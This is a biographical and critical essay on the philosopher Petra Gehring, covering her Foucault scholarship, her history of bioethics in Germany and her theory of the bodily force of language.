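# Petra Gehring: from Foucault scholarship to theoretical philosophy and digital policy at TU Darmstadt

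## What was Petra Gehring's path to the chair in Darmstadt?

Petra Gehring, born in Düsseldorf in 1961, is a German philosopher who has been professor of theoretical philosophy at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) since 2002. Her early work deals with late twentieth-century French philosophy, especially Michel Foucault, who wrote histories of madness, punishment and sexuality to show how closely knowledge and power depend on each other. She has since written on biological life, dreams, death and language, and most recently on the history of bioethics (the applied ethics of medicine and the life sciences) in Germany.

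Petra Gehring's name comes up in two largely unrelated settings, the German discussion of Foucault and other French thinkers, and digital policy. In 2017 she became chair of the Rat für Informationsinfrastrukturen (RfII), which advises Germany's federal and state governments and research institutions on scientific information infrastructures, and since April 2020 she has directed the Hessian Centre for Responsible Digitality (ZEVEDI). The short author's biography in Suhrkamp's *Petra Gehring* ranges from the history of metaphysics to the methods of the digital humanities, which study texts and culture with computers. She also has an entry in a computer science bibliography, dblp's *Petra Gehring*, which doesn't reflect her books on Foucault. It includes a co-written article from 2019 on metaphors and public opinion during the Arab Spring, and one from 2024, in a data-protection journal, on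 whether learning systems can be neutral.

### Studies, degrees and the appointment

Gehring studied philosophy, political science and law at the universities of Gießen, Marburg and Bochum, according to TU Darmstadt's *Biographical Note*. Law seems to have been more than a side subject. In 2005 Gehring's research interests still included the violence inherent in the legal form, and a later project on the concept of life aimed to examine how legal reformers around 1900 used the word.

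Gehring then earned a doctorate at Bochum in 1992 and completed the habilitation at Hagen in 2000. Both dates come from the author note to Gehring's *Petra Gehring* (2020), a short contribution to a collection on the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. The habilitation is the post-doctoral qualification that traditionally makes a German scholar eligible for a professorship. Candidates usually earn it with a second large thesis, and philosophers of Gehring's generation had almost no other way to obtain a chair.

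Darmstadt appointed Gehring two years later. Her doctorate, habilitation and chair belong to three different places, which is normal in Germany, where universities have long been reluctant to promote their own people to professorships. It is less usual for a philosopher to hold a chair at a technical university like TU Darmstadt, where philosophers work among engineers and computer scientists.

Gehring's chair is in theoretical philosophy, which in Germany is an administrative category as much as an intellectual one. It covers metaphysics, knowledge, language and science, and leaves ethics and politics to "practical philosophy". Her work fits this category rather loosely. Several of the research areas that TU Darmstadt lists for her fit easily, such as the history of philosophical concepts, and metaphysics and its critics in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Technology and power fit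 less well, as does applied ethics, which is listed "as a political field", meaning something to study from outside. When the historian Barbara Orland of the University of Basel interviewed Gehring in 2008, she addressed her as a political philosopher in the opening question, and Gehring took up the description without correcting it.

### Phenomenology and post-structuralism

Two philosophical schools shaped this work, and histories of philosophy often present them as rivals. Phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded at the start of the twentieth century, describes how things appear in experience before any theory explains them. Its first step is the *epoché*, in which the philosopher suspends the everyday belief that the world is simply there and attends to how it comes to appear that way. Post-structuralism is a loose label for French thinkers from the 1960s onwards, such as Foucault,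 Jacques Derrida and Jean-François Lyotard. Few of them liked the label. They took from the structuralists the idea that meaning arises from differences within a system of signs, not from what a speaker has in mind, but they doubted that any such system is closed or stable.

The schools disagree about the subject, the "I" that has experiences. Phenomenologists begin with the subject, while Foucault preferred to begin with discourse, the ordered practice of speaking and writing that determines what can count as a serious statement at a given time. He treated the subject as one of the products of discourse.

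Gehring seems never to have felt obliged to choose between studying discourse and studying the body. In the 2008 interview *Medienwandel und Biopolitik als historisch-epistemologische Themen*, Orland raised a complaint then common among historians of the body, that studying only discourses about bodies misses the body itself, which no description can fully capture. Gehring answered that her early enthusiasm for Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Foucault and Michel Serres had made this either-or useless to her. Merleau-Ponty was a phenomenologist of perception and the living body, and Serres a philosopher of science, but in all three she found a way of thinking about transitions and mixtures. She conceded that bodies are not objects like others, since people have a world only through them, but pointed out that the same is true of language, which also has a material side.

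That is a passing recollection from long after the fact, and it is too little to build an intellectual biography on. The two-page essay *Wie Phänomenologie interveniert* (Gehring, 2011) is more informative about what Gehring takes phenomenology to be. It discusses Bernhard Waldenfels, a German phenomenologist whose main theme is the alien, meaning whatever does not fit into a familiar order. Gehring distinguishes two ways in which the familiar can turn strange. It can happen slowly and almost unnoticed, or something can break in all at once. The *epoché* is of the second kind, a deliberate break made to gain radical distance. Yet before making that break, a phenomenologist also needs a sense that anything familiar could turn strange at any time. A philosophy that holds to both the break and this sense has nothing fixed to rely on, and it aims to unsettle.

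On Gehring's account, Waldenfels's philosophy intervenes in the social world patiently and without grand gestures. He starts from extremes, but shows that they are fairly easy to reach and that the middle between them is the surprising place. New possibilities open through small cracks in the ground. Gehring remarks that phenomenologists talk a little too often of "foundation", where Waldenfels finds the strange already under our feet. This picture of phenomenology is partisan, and Husserl, who wanted philosophy to be a rigorous science, might not have recognised it. But it makes the step to Foucault short, because his histories also take something that looks natural, such as sexuality, and make it strange by showing when and how it came about.

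### Standing in the discipline

The German Society for Phenomenological Research took a similarly broad view of phenomenology, at least officially, when its members elected Gehring president in 2005. TU Darmstadt's announcement, Feuck's *TU Darmstadt-Professorin Gehring an die Spitze der Phänomenologen gewählt* (2005), lists Derrida, Gilles Deleuze and Foucault among the important representatives of phenomenological thought, alongside Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. Many specialists would object to Foucault's inclusion, but the vote for Gehring was unanimous and came only three years after her appointment to the chair.

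The society began in Munich in 1971. By 2005 the well-known centres of phenomenology in Germany included the universities of Freiburg, Cologne, Trier, Wuppertal, Würzburg and Bochum, where Gehring had taken her doctorate. Darmstadt was a newcomer, and Feuck emphasised that a technical university was becoming a centre of phenomenology for the first time, though this emphasis may be partly university publicity. Gehring's term of office was two years, and her duties included bringing the next international congress to Darmstadt in 2007. Karl Mertens of Würzburg became vice-president, and Marc Rölli, a colleague from Darmstadt, became general secretary.

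Gehring was also a managing co-editor of the *Historisches Wörterbuch der Philosophie* ("historical dictionary of philosophy"), the standard German reference work on philosophical terms. It appeared in Basel between 1971 and 2007 under the editors Joachim Ritter, Karlfried Gründer and Gottfried Gabriel. Its articles follow a term through the texts, often from Greek antiquity onwards, and document who used it, in what sense, and when the sense shifted. Germans call this method *Begriffsgeschichte*, or conceptual history. Gehring was about ten years old when the first volume came out, so she must have worked on the later ones.

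Gehring used the same method in her project at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin in the academic year 2010/11. The Wissenschaftskolleg is an institute for advanced study that invites scholars and scientists, usually for a year, to work on their own projects alongside people from other fields. The fellows announced for that year included the biologist Mike Boots, the economist Robert Boyer and the historian Zewde Bahru.

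Gehring's subject was the word "life". Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin's *Petra Gehring, Dr. phil* outlines four lines of work. One concerned "life" and the "value of life" in the literature of legal reform before and around 1900. Another followed "quality of life" through German social ethics and social policy after the Second World War. Gehring also wanted to trace how the English and German words had influenced each other and how the programme of the "life sciences" arose, and to collect some metaphors for life.

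Gehring set out the historical argument in a colloquium on 7 January 2011. She argued that a new concept of life, which treated life almost as a natural substance, appeared around 1800, when chemistry and biology took shape. It joined a much older concept, the life that a person leads and can tell as a story. Physiology, population research, cell biology and genetics later made the newer concept the scientific model case. But Gehring denied that its history can be written as purely biological, because ideas of moral and social life, of action and will, always accompanied it and interfered with it. By about 1900, on this account, a single continuous concept of life, closely tied to "reality" and "value", had replaced what remained of the Romantic contrast between nature and mind. Specialists in any of these sciences could dispute the details, but the type of project is more relevant to her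 career in philosophy. It resembles an article for the dictionary, expanded beyond that format to cover law, medicine and social policy.

Gehring also sits on the editorial boards of the *Journal Phänomenologie* and the *Jahrbuch Technikphilosophie*, a yearbook for the philosophy of technology. In 2022 she joined the board of the *Deutsche Zeitschrift für Philosophie*, one of the main general journals of philosophy in German. She was on the editorial team of the *Zeitschrift für Ideengeschichte*, which covers the history of ideas, until September 2022, and she advises the *Philosophisches Jahrbuch*. Three of these five journals address philosophers or historians of ideas in general, which suggests that her reputation extends beyond readers of Foucault.

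Gehring also gained some recognition outside the universities. In 2009 the writer Ingeborg Gleichauf published a revised edition of *Denken aus Leidenschaft*, a book of portraits of women philosophers, and added two living ones, Martha Nussbaum and Gehring. The other six portraits include Hannah Arendt, Simone de Beauvoir and Simone Weil. Gleichauf (2009) describes Gehring as curious about concepts, texts, scientific problems and everyday phenomena, and heads the chapter with Gehring's description of herself, "Ich bin eine unruhige Philosophin" (I am a restless philosopher). The book is an introduction that its publisher, dtv, recommends for readers from the age of fourteen, so it is better evidence of her public visibility than of her rank among philosophers.

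### The main books

Gehring's principal books, with the year of publication, are these:

- 1994: *Innen des Außen – Außen des Innen* (Inside of the Outside, Outside of the Inside), on Foucault, Derrida and Lyotard
- 2004: *Foucault – Die Philosophie im Archiv* (Foucault: Philosophy in the Archive)
- 2006: *Was ist Biomacht?* (What Is Biopower?), on Foucault's name for power that works by managing and enhancing the life of bodies and populations
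- 2008: *Traum und Wirklichkeit* (Dream and Reality), the history of a distinction
- 2010: *Theorien des Todes* (Theories of Death), an introduction
- 2019: *Über die Körperkraft von Sprache* (On the Bodily Force of Language), studies of the speech act, an utterance that does something in being said, such as promising, ordering or insulting
- 2025: *Biegsame Expertise* (Malleable Expertise), the history of bioethics in Germany

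Sources differ on the last date. Suhrkamp, the book's publisher, gives 2024 on its English-language page, while the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin lists it under 2025.

Gehring has continued to work on the history of philosophy while serving on committees. The publications by or with Gehring listed in frommann-holzboog's *Petra Gehring* include a 2023 volume on Hans Blumenberg, the German philosopher who made the study of metaphors, or "metaphorology", a branch of conceptual history. On 27 January 2026, Gehring gave a lecture on three old terms at the Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, a research institute in Bad Homburg near Frankfurt. A research group on the varieties of premodern Christianity hosted the lecture, which the institute announced in *World Time, Lifetime, Existence*. The lecture's title recalls Blumenberg's 1986 book *Lebenszeit und Weltzeit* (Lifetime and World Time), about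 the mismatch between a person's short life and the time of a world that existed before it and will continue after it.

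## What did Gehring make of Foucault, biopower and bioethics?

Gehring's first book, *Innen des Außen – Außen des Innen* (1994), takes up a problem that Foucault, Derrida and Lyotard shared, which is how anyone can criticise an order of language or knowledge if that order determines what people can sensibly say. A critic speaking from inside the order seems bound by its rules, but nobody would understand a critic speaking from outside it. The title suggests doubt about whether anyone can keep inside and outside apart.

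Derrida denied that a reader can ever get completely outside text. Lyotard studied disputes in which the parties share no rule that a judge could use to decide between them. Foucault looked for the limits of an order in what it excluded, such as madness. Philosophers at Bochum were also interested in such limits in the 1980s. Waldenfels, the phenomenologist of the alien, taught there, and his *Ordnung im Zwielicht* (Order in the Twilight) of 1987 argues that every order arises by selecting some possibilities and excluding others. Gehring took her doctorate at Bochum two years before her own book came out, so these discussions are its natural background.

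### Philosophy in the archive

Ten years later Gehring published a book devoted to Foucault alone, *Foucault – Die Philosophie im Archiv*. "Archive" is a technical term from Foucault's *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969). It refers to the rules that determine which statements can appear in a given period, how they relate to one another and how long they stay in use, rather than to a collection of documents. A French doctor around 1830 could diagnose "monomania", a madness confined to a single idea, and colleagues would take the diagnosis seriously. A doctor who used the word today would not be making the same statement. Psychiatry is one discourse, while the archive is the wider system in which such discourses form and change.

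Philosophy "in" the archive would then be philosophy done on historical material, without a separate, overarching theory. Gehring's irritation with readers who ignore this shows how much it matters to her. In *Foucault für alle Zwecke* ("Foucault for all purposes"), Gehring (2020) reviewed a volume of sixteen essays that Oliver Marchart and Renate Martinsen had edited for political theorists, and recommended four of them.

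Her objections are mostly about method. One contributor reads Foucault's account of power as a theory of being, in the tradition of Spinoza, and Gehring replies that this brings in basic concepts that Foucault rejected. She prefers an essay showing how rarely Foucault used the phrase "historical ontology", and adds that even when he did, he may only have meant that ontologies have a history. Several contributors apply his late lectures on *parrhesia*, the risky truth-telling of ancient Greece, to present-day democracy. Gehring asks why anyone would do so when Foucault placed *parrhesia* firmly in antiquity. Another contributor sees the old measures against plague and leprosy repeated in the European Union's border policy. Gehring objects that the policy merely "reminds" the contributor of those measures, and that the analysis leaves out the law of the sea, military thinking and economics.

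Gehring wants authors to say which Foucault they mean: a body of work to be read closely, a political intellectual, a foil, or just an "ism". This is a strict standard, and she doesn't quite keep to it herself. In *Biegsame Expertise*, Gehring (2025) concedes that one has to stretch Foucault's concept of discourse to apply it to bioethics, because bioethics has no clear contours as an order of speech. She calls it a constantly improvising discourse amid other discourses. But she says that she is stretching the concept, and how far, which is roughly what she asks of the political theorists.

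### Biopower and the price of life

Foucault introduced biopower in 1976 by contrasting it with the sovereign's old right to kill subjects or let them live. He argued that a power that fosters life developed alongside this right from the seventeenth century onwards. It trains individual bodies to be useful and manages populations through birth rates, hygiene and life expectancy. People rarely experience it as oppression, since it comes with the promise of health.

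*Was ist Biomacht?* (2006) carries the subtitle "On the doubtful surplus value of life". "Surplus value" is Marx's term for what workers produce beyond what their employer pays them. Gehring argues that "life" itself has become something from which people expect a gain of this kind. Her related article in *Biomacht Ökonomien* covers the technical, economic and social side of this change under two headings, circulating body substances and circulating body data. Nobody can hand over the life they lead to someone else, but a clinic can take blood, egg cells, kidneys and genetic data from one person, test and store them, and use them for another.

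Fertilisation in the laboratory is a good example. In the later book, Gehring describes how it separates the making of an embryo from any pregnancy that may follow. Doctors can then freeze embryos, examine them, choose among them and even choose which woman will carry the child. Each step adds something that parents may want. Another chapter of the 2006 book, on the "right to death", makes it easier to see why the gain may be doubtful. Gehring traces this phrase, which sounds like a recent demand of liberal patients, to the eugenics movement around 1900. The eugenicists concluded that if the value of life can rise, it can also fall.

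In her Berlin project on the concept of life, Gehring gave this a longer history. Its three stages were the quasi-material concept from around 1800, the fusion of "life" with "value" by about 1900, and the concept "around 2000", after the rise of the life sciences. By then, Gehring observed, the word could mean something measurable and also whatever escapes measurement, such as the liveliness of a work of art or the good life of the moralists. People even contrast life with science, treating life as the reality in which things may still turn out differently from what scientists think. She only speculated about why such a changeable word has produced such a stable way of talking. One practical consequence appears in the book on bioethics, where the arguments keep returning to "life" as a value word, ahead of reason, health or justice.

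### A history of bioethics in Germany

*Biegsame Expertise*, at 1,343 pages by far the longest of Gehring's books, examines what bioethics is and what makes it successful and powerful. Hospitals, parliaments and health insurers all use bioethics, and school curricula include it, yet a few decades ago hardly anyone in Germany knew the word.

Gehring had written several essays on bioethics when she met the sociologist Günter Feuerstein in 2012 and found that he had a plan similar to hers. Their joint project was based in Hamburg and Darmstadt, according to Universität Hamburg's *Geschichte der Bioethik in Deutschland von 1970 bis 2010*. The sociologist Ludger Fittkau later took Feuerstein's place. Over ten years, the interviewers held nearly ninety conversations with people who had helped to establish bioethics between 1970 and 2010. Positions in bioethics are easy to look up, so the interviewers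 focused on how people produce bioethics, including the informal work on committees and with the press that leaves few documents. Gehring quotes the conversations anonymously. Some people declined to talk and others had died, so the sample leans towards people still willing to discuss the subject.

Gehring combines interviews with archival research, close reading, conceptual history and discourse analysis, and calls the result experimental. She gives eleven features of bioethics to look for rather than a definition, because the participants disagreed about what it was and some avoided the word for tactical reasons. Participants in bioethics, as she describes it, present the field as applied and interdisciplinary, claim to answer urgent problems that new technology has created, advise politicians, and admit people without academic expertise, such as patients. The field also has its own classics,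 such as *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress.

The book is therefore arranged by subject rather than as a single story. Gehring goes through law, the churches and their theologies, medicine, gene technology, philosophy and social science, and then the ethics centres. A second part deals with party politics, critics of bioethics, feminists and the mass media. Each chapter runs through the decades again, so the same events reappear from different perspectives. This makes the book long, but to write a single narrative Gehring would have had to decide in advance which discipline bioethics belonged to.

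This approach rules out two familiar accounts of how German bioethics began. Gehring argues that it was not a late copy of the American model, since the legal system, the media and many of the decisive cases were different. She also argues that it didn't begin with the reckoning with Nazi medicine. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Geneva oath of 1948 restated prohibitions that were supposed to be beyond discussion. They involved no weighing of cases and no debate between disciplines. Some historians see the start of medical ethics in these codes, and on a broader definition of ethics they have a point. But Gehring distinguishes fixing a taboo from opening a question, and the rest of the book depends on that distinction.

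### How bioethics regulates

Critics of bioethics often say that interested parties misuse it. The medical historian Axel W. Bauer, a former member of the German Ethics Council, made this criticism in a collection of lectures, and Gehring (2018), in *Druckvolle Politisierung*, found much of it perceptive. But she thought Bauer had stopped too early, because if researchers or politicians use ethics as a tranquilliser, one still has to ask why ethical talk has that effect, whatever its users intend.

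Gehring argued in 2025 that bioethics regulates indirectly. Ordinary power intervenes in a given reality, for example when a legislator forbids something or a ministry funds it. Bioethics instead changes what she calls the "reality values" of things, and makes people less likely to see them as realities at all.

People at a sickbed or in a laboratory are troubled by something they regard as simply given. Ethicists translate the worry into options for a decision, using words such as "dilemma", "value" and "conflict of aims". Each option comes with arguments that count as sound or unsound. The participants, who may hold very different convictions, then discuss which option they could justify. Nobody has told them what to think, but they can now treat what was a fact at the outset as one consideration to weigh against others.

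Organ transplantation shows why this is a form of power. Surgeons may not take the heart of a living person. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion, brain death, which counts a deep and irreversible coma as death even while the heart beats. German medical guidelines followed within months. The prohibition on killing did not change, but it no longer covered these patients. Gehring leaves open whether transplantation created the ethical problem or whether a new view of dying first made transplantation thinkable, and compares the question to the chicken and the egg. If nobody can say which came first, it is hard to show how much of the change was due to ethics and how much to the ventilator.

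### The Erlangen case

In the autumn of 1992, doctors at the university hospital in Erlangen declared Marion P., a young woman in about the fourteenth week of pregnancy, brain-dead after an accident. They decided to keep her body functioning for months, until they could deliver the child by caesarean section, and then to switch off the machines. Her parents at first wanted this done at once. The hospital's ethics committee of doctors from several fields, forensic physicians and lawyers met, and after talks with the doctors the parents agreed to go on. A public body was to cover the costs, up to almost 100,000 marks. The pregnancy ended in a miscarriage that November.

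Gehring uses a long 1992 report in the news magazine *Der Spiegel* to show how routine ethics had become. In 1968 the magazine had described the first heart transplants as a matter for doctors, lawyers, theologians and everyone else who shuddered at the news. It mentioned no ethicists because there were none yet. In 1992 its reporters distinguished ethics from morality and set out one professional assessment after another. A leading specialist in perinatal medicine recommended that a case without precedent should go to an ethics committee with a theologian on it, and the hospital presented the decision as the work of a team.

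Gehring doesn't apply her thesis about reality values to the case at this point, but it fits quite well. The woman's death would once have settled the matter, because people accepted that when a woman died early in pregnancy, the child died too. The Munich moral theologian Johannes Gründel still argued this way and wanted to let nature take its course. After the committee had met, her death was only one circumstance to weigh, along with the burden on the parents, the costs and the child's prospects. Even whether she was dead became uncertain, as critics asked how a woman who was carrying a child could be dead at all.

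One remaining difficulty is that the doctors also exercised very direct power, using a ventilator and drugs and adjusting a body's whole metabolism to a pregnancy. A committee may have made this acceptable, but the doctors did it with more than talk. The other difficulty is the word "weakens", because in Erlangen the embryo became more real as a "life" with claims of its own. The hospital's director spoke of the child's right to life and derived from it a claim to modern technology. A second formulation in the book fits the case better. There Gehring writes, more neutrally, that ethics alters the reality values of situations, which allows for gains as well as losses.

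Not everybody accepted the new values. Alice Schwarzer, the best-known feminist in Germany, called the procedure perverse, and 82 per cent of callers in a telephone poll by the tabloid *Bild* said it was wrong for a dead woman to give birth. The callers were not a representative sample, but the protest was real. Gehring's chapter headings reflect the disagreement. She uses the press's name for the case, "the Erlangen baby", in the heading on Catholic medical ethics, and "the dying woman of Erlangen" in the one on feminism.

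The law on embryos is a clearer example. As Gehring reads Germany's Embryo Protection Act, doctors may produce only as many embryos as they intend to transfer to the woman, and three at most. The lawyer Jochen Taupitz argued in a commentary that the limit refers to embryos fit for transfer, so a doctor who expects some to fail may produce four, or even six or seven. Gehring reports that courts have accepted this "German middle way", which changed the meaning of the limit without Parliament changing the number. She herself wonders whether this is ethics or just clever legal interpretation.

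The Australian philosopher Peter Singer held that parents and doctors may in some cases kill severely disabled newborns. From 1989, disability activists stopped several of his lectures in Germany and refused any discussion with him, even at universities. Most academics who commented thought this intolerant. On Gehring's theory, the refusal was at least consistent. If a debate turns the right to life of disabled children into one position among others, those who join it have already lost something, however well they argue. The legal philosopher Norbert Hoerster, who defended similar views, went to the public prosecutor over leaflets calling for a boycott of his classes, and retired early in 1998. Gehring thought his case exposed a contradiction, because bioethicists want a debate with the whole of society but appeal to academic freedom when members of the public object.

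### Form, power and distance

The sociologist of science Marc Strotmann reviewed the book for the online journal *Soziopolis* in *Bioethik als flexible Machtform* (Strotmann 2025). He calls it a highly original history of knowledge and admires Gehring's ear for the informal and theatrical side of bioethics, but finds it long-winded in places. His main reservation is that the closing chapters describe bioethics as a "form", and specifically as an enormously flexible form of power, without defining "form" precisely enough, which may disappoint readers after more than a thousand pages.

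Strotmann excuses this on the grounds that only an open concept does justice to such a pliable object. That seems too generous, since a flexible object doesn't require a vague concept. The reasoning also risks becoming circular, with flexibility explaining why bioethics succeeds everywhere and that success serving as the evidence of its flexibility. Gehring's best defence is probably the search image from the introduction. Her eleven features exclude some things, including the Nuremberg Code, so "form" can't mean just anything. They do less to explain why this particular combination should be so powerful.

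Universität Bern's *Governing by Values* (2019), a Swiss project, makes a more modest claim about the same development. It describes medical ethics and bioethics as ambivalent because they turn new technologies into problems but also provide procedures that legitimise them and create trust. Historians can check this fairly directly by looking at what happened to a technology after a committee had dealt with it. Gehring's thesis is harder to confirm because it concerns what people take to be real. Suhrkamp, the publisher, promises a theory of the power of applied ethics in its summary of *Malleable Expertise / Biegsame Expertise*. "Theory" is a strong word for it, but Gehring has certainly identified an effect that the usual complaint about vested interests does not cover.

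It is unclear how far bioethicists would recognise themselves in all this. Strotmann's approval doesn't settle the question, because he studies research on neurotechnology and belongs to the same observing tradition as the book. Gehring insists that she is observing bioethics rather than doing it. She admits that she had earlier joined some of the controversies, mostly as a sceptic, and says she has tried to turn this scepticism into a distance that lets her be both critical and fair. The distinction between observing and taking part is hard to maintain. She suspects that "applied ethics" may be a contradiction in terms, because ethics since Kant has reflected on morality without handing out moral advice. Many applied ethicists would answer that reasoned advice is what moral philosophy is for, and a reader who agrees with them will find Gehring less neutral than she intends to be.

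## How can language act on bodies, according to Gehring?

In *Über die Körperkraft von Sprache*, Gehring (2019) argues that language has a physical force of its own. She examines how people involve their bodies when they talk, roar, read or keep silent. The book's nine chapters seem at first to have little in common. One is about the nymph Echo, whose punishment was to repeat the words of others. In another, Gehring treats make-up as communication in front of mirrors. In a third, she asks whether a voice can lie, using the case of Klaus Barbie, the Gestapo chief of Lyon who lived in Bolivia as Klaus Altmann.

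The subtitle, "studies of the speech act", refers to speech act theory, which the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin presented in lectures in 1955. Gehring calls her own position, for want of a better word, "post-speech-act theory".

### Austin's speech acts

Philosophers had mostly treated sentences as descriptions, which are either true or false. Austin pointed to sentences that carry out an act instead of describing something. Someone who says "I name this ship" at a launch names the ship by saying so, and someone who writes "I bequeath my watch to my brother" in a will makes a bequest. He called such utterances performative.

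Austin then distinguished several things a speaker does with almost any utterance. Suppose a farmer tells a walker, "There's a bull in that field." The farmer has produced a meaningful sentence, which Austin called the locutionary act. In saying it, the farmer has also warned the walker, which is the illocutionary act. If the walker is frightened, the farmer has also performed a perlocutionary act by causing that effect.

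Warning someone is an illocutionary act, and Austin thought such acts rest on convention. This is most obvious in ceremonies, where the right person has to carry out an accepted procedure in the right circumstances. A passer-by who grabs the bottle and shouts a name at the ship hasn't named it, however loudly they shout. Frightening someone is different, because no convention guarantees that an utterance will cause fright. When philosophers speak of the "force" of an utterance, they usually mean its conventional force.

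Insults fit this scheme badly, because nobody can insult another person just by saying "I insult you". In *Verletzende Worte. Eine Einleitung*, the introduction to a 2007 collection on hurtful speech, Herrmann and Kuch recall that Austin was amused by one exception, the German student duellists who challenged each other with more or less these words. Herrmann and Kuch suspect that speech-act theorists neglected verbal violence partly because insults didn't fit the scheme. The theorists may also have been more interested in what speakers create, such as a marriage or an honorary title, than in what they damage.

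### Discourse, performance and practice

The book's blurb summarizes Gehring's complaint that philosophers of language separate content from form, while scholars of culture fall back on the "magic word" of "discursive practices". In the introduction, she observes that some researchers study a whole language as a system and others a single text, and that some measure syllables while others interpret meanings. If these approaches were pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, they wouldn't fit together. She suspects that digital technology may deepen the division, since language technologies work partly by separating form from content.

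Gehring holds that there is neither pure data nor pure meaning. Anything in language is also in some way a thing, such as ink, a recording or the column of air a speaker sets moving. Objects can also carry language, as a collector's cup does with the writing on its base.

Gehring is hard on the word "discourse", although she had worked with it for twenty-five years. She writes that it has become a kind of season ticket, which lets scholars agree quickly while meaning quite different things. For Jürgen Habermas, discourse is a process of reaching rational agreement, which is not what Foucault meant by it. Habermas is interested in an ideal and Foucault in the past, so neither concept is designed for the moment when someone speaks. In a footnote, Gehring adds that Foucault himself defined discourse as a regulated practice and not, in the end, as something linguistic, so her irritation is mainly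 with his readers.

Gehring is also critical of the term "performance". In the 2000s, scholars extended Austin's idea to gender roles, works of art and pictures. Gehring thinks this diluted the idea and made every effect of a symbol look like the result of an authoritative pronouncement. She calls this approach "juridical" because it models the effects of speech on commands and legal norms. For example, a couple are married once they have said the words, whether or not their voices tremble, so a theorist who starts from weddings has no reason to pay attention to the trembling.

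The charge is fair to those who generalised from ceremonies, but less fair to Austin. He allowed for effects that no convention produces, though he said much less about how they come about.

Gehring doesn't think the concept of "practice" solves the problem either. If everything people do is action, calling speech action adds little. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu suggested using "practice" more narrowly, for the silent, bodily side of behaviour. But she thinks that anyone who separates practice from language in order to give language a foundation can never get from practice back to speech.

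### Words as blows

*Körperkraft* is the ordinary German word for physical strength. Gehring admits that it sounds a little paradoxical when applied to language. She uses it first of all as a guide for connecting scattered observations, but she also insists that language has physical force in the literal sense. The idea owes a good deal to Merleau-Ponty. On this view, people do not only live "in" a body but are that body, and they speak and listen as bodies. Speech is therefore never purely mental, and it needs no special link to act on the body.

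Gehring made the boldest version of the claim in an essay for the 2007 collection, which has the same title as the later book and is probably the basis of its chapter on words and violence. As Herrmann and Kuch summarise it, speech can work as a thing that strikes when violence is at its most extreme. The utterance is then hardly a speech act and comes close to a silent action, a blow. The person it hits doesn't first have to translate it into a meaning, and the speaker's social power no longer matters. The words still have meaning, but the listener feels a pressure that exceeds it.

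Gehring denies that, in extreme cases, words affect the body only after the listener has understood them and felt fear or shame as a result. Her claim differs from the familiar view that words have psychological effects, which then make the face redden or the heart race. She also rejects the matching view of the speaker, in which an emotion already exists inside and the voice lets it out.

Gehring thus adds to Austin's account an effect of speech that depends on neither convention nor the listener's understanding. Jean-Jacques Lecercle had also looked for such an effect. Following the writer Elias Canetti, he treated commands and interrogations as speech with material effects on the body of the person addressed.

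### Chanting and hate

Gehring's most detailed example is the chanting of a crowd. The German word, *Skandieren*, originally meant reciting verse so that the metre was audible. Cicero extended this kind of measure beyond poetry and called anything the ear can measure "number", the Greek "rhythm". Gehring is interested in a less refined practice that takes more than one person, in which people shout words or sentence fragments together in rhythm, sometimes until only a howl is left.

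Suppose several hundred demonstrators stand outside a refugee hostel and shout "Out! Out! Out!" In Austin's terms, they make a demand or a threat by uttering a word. The conventions of political protest help others recognise it as such. Its further effects include fear among the people inside and growing confidence among those outside. A psychologist might add that the demonstrators are expressing their hatred of the residents.

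That account explains quite well why the residents and the police would take the shouting seriously. But the first "Out!" already expressed the whole demand, so analyzing the content explains little about the fortieth. In such an analysis, repetition and rhythm look like mere emphasis, though they distinguish chanting from a spoken demand.

For Gehring they are central. She argues that hate "germinates as a deed". The members of a chanting crowd make the hate together, rather than releasing a feeling each had stored up beforehand. They experience it through its effects, which then carry the chanting further. The physical performance produces and heightens their shared certainty of hating more than any hateful message does. It accompanies the words, but may also overwhelm or replace them.

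Gehring concludes that hate is bound to language and also resembles it. People can learn hate, stylise it and read it in one another. She considers calling it "hate work". She does not think that chanting has to end in hate.

Gehring says that chanting can rouse, shape and steer hate. If she is right, anyone who can start a chant and keep it going has some control over what the crowd feels. She suggests that chanting is perhaps a "political technique", a term she takes from Foucault's late lectures on antiquity. She later criticized political theorists for applying those lectures to the present.

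Gehring's account is weakest on where the hate comes from. People who travel to a demonstration outside a refugee hostel have usually chosen to go, and they rarely arrive without opinions. Gehring's own verb, "wake", suggests that something was already there. It is more plausible that chanting turns vague resentment into a definite, shared hatred. This would still contradict the picture of the drawer, because the resentment would change as it was expressed. Gehring describes her approach as a heuristic and not a theory, so she may be content with this weaker claim.

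### Convention and the listener

Other writers on verbal violence explain the harm without appealing to bodily force. Judith Butler argues that insults get their power from repetition, since a speaker who uses one cites all its earlier uses. Bourdieu traces the power to the speaker's authority or to the social standing of the categories in the insult. Both wrote before Gehring's essay, but their accounts explain something hers does not. A racial slur wounds more than a nonsense word shouted at the same volume because of the slur's history.

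Gehring's criticism of juridical thinking provides part of a reply. Convention can explain why an utterance counts as an insult, but a person may know that it counts as one and feel nothing, so something more has to happen before the person reels. Butler and Bourdieu could accept this and still say that history and authority determine how strongly the word affects the person.

The sociologist Gertrud Nunner-Winkler raised a different objection in 2004, arguing that speech acts can never be acts of violence because they hurt only through the hearer's "special sensitivity". She too was making a general claim, not replying to Gehring. Herrmann and Kuch point out that her argument resembles the everyday defence "Can't you take a joke?", which blames the victim. This resemblance makes the argument unattractive but doesn't refute it.

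In his fieldwork in Kabylia, in northern Algeria, Bourdieu found that an insult remained "virtual" until the insulted man reacted. He could accept the dishonour, treat the challenge as beneath him, or answer so that the dishonour fell back on the insulter. A punch takes effect without a reply. Gehring could say that the word has already hit before anyone thinks of an answer, but then its bodily force is limited to the first moment of a longer exchange.

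The most serious difficulty for Gehring comes from an example in *Symbolische Verletzbarkeit und sprachliche Gewalt*, another essay in the 2007 collection. Kuch and Herrmann argue there that words can wound precisely because they are symbolic. People owe their place among others to being addressed, and hurtful speech can push them to the edge of that place or out of it. Their example is a slap in the face, which may be physically slight but still humiliates. If even a real blow wounds mainly through what it means, then comparing a word to a blow does not remove meaning from the explanation. Kuch and Herrmann do not draw this conclusion about Gehring, and they borrow her expression "communication death" for what happens to people who have lost the ability to communicate with others.

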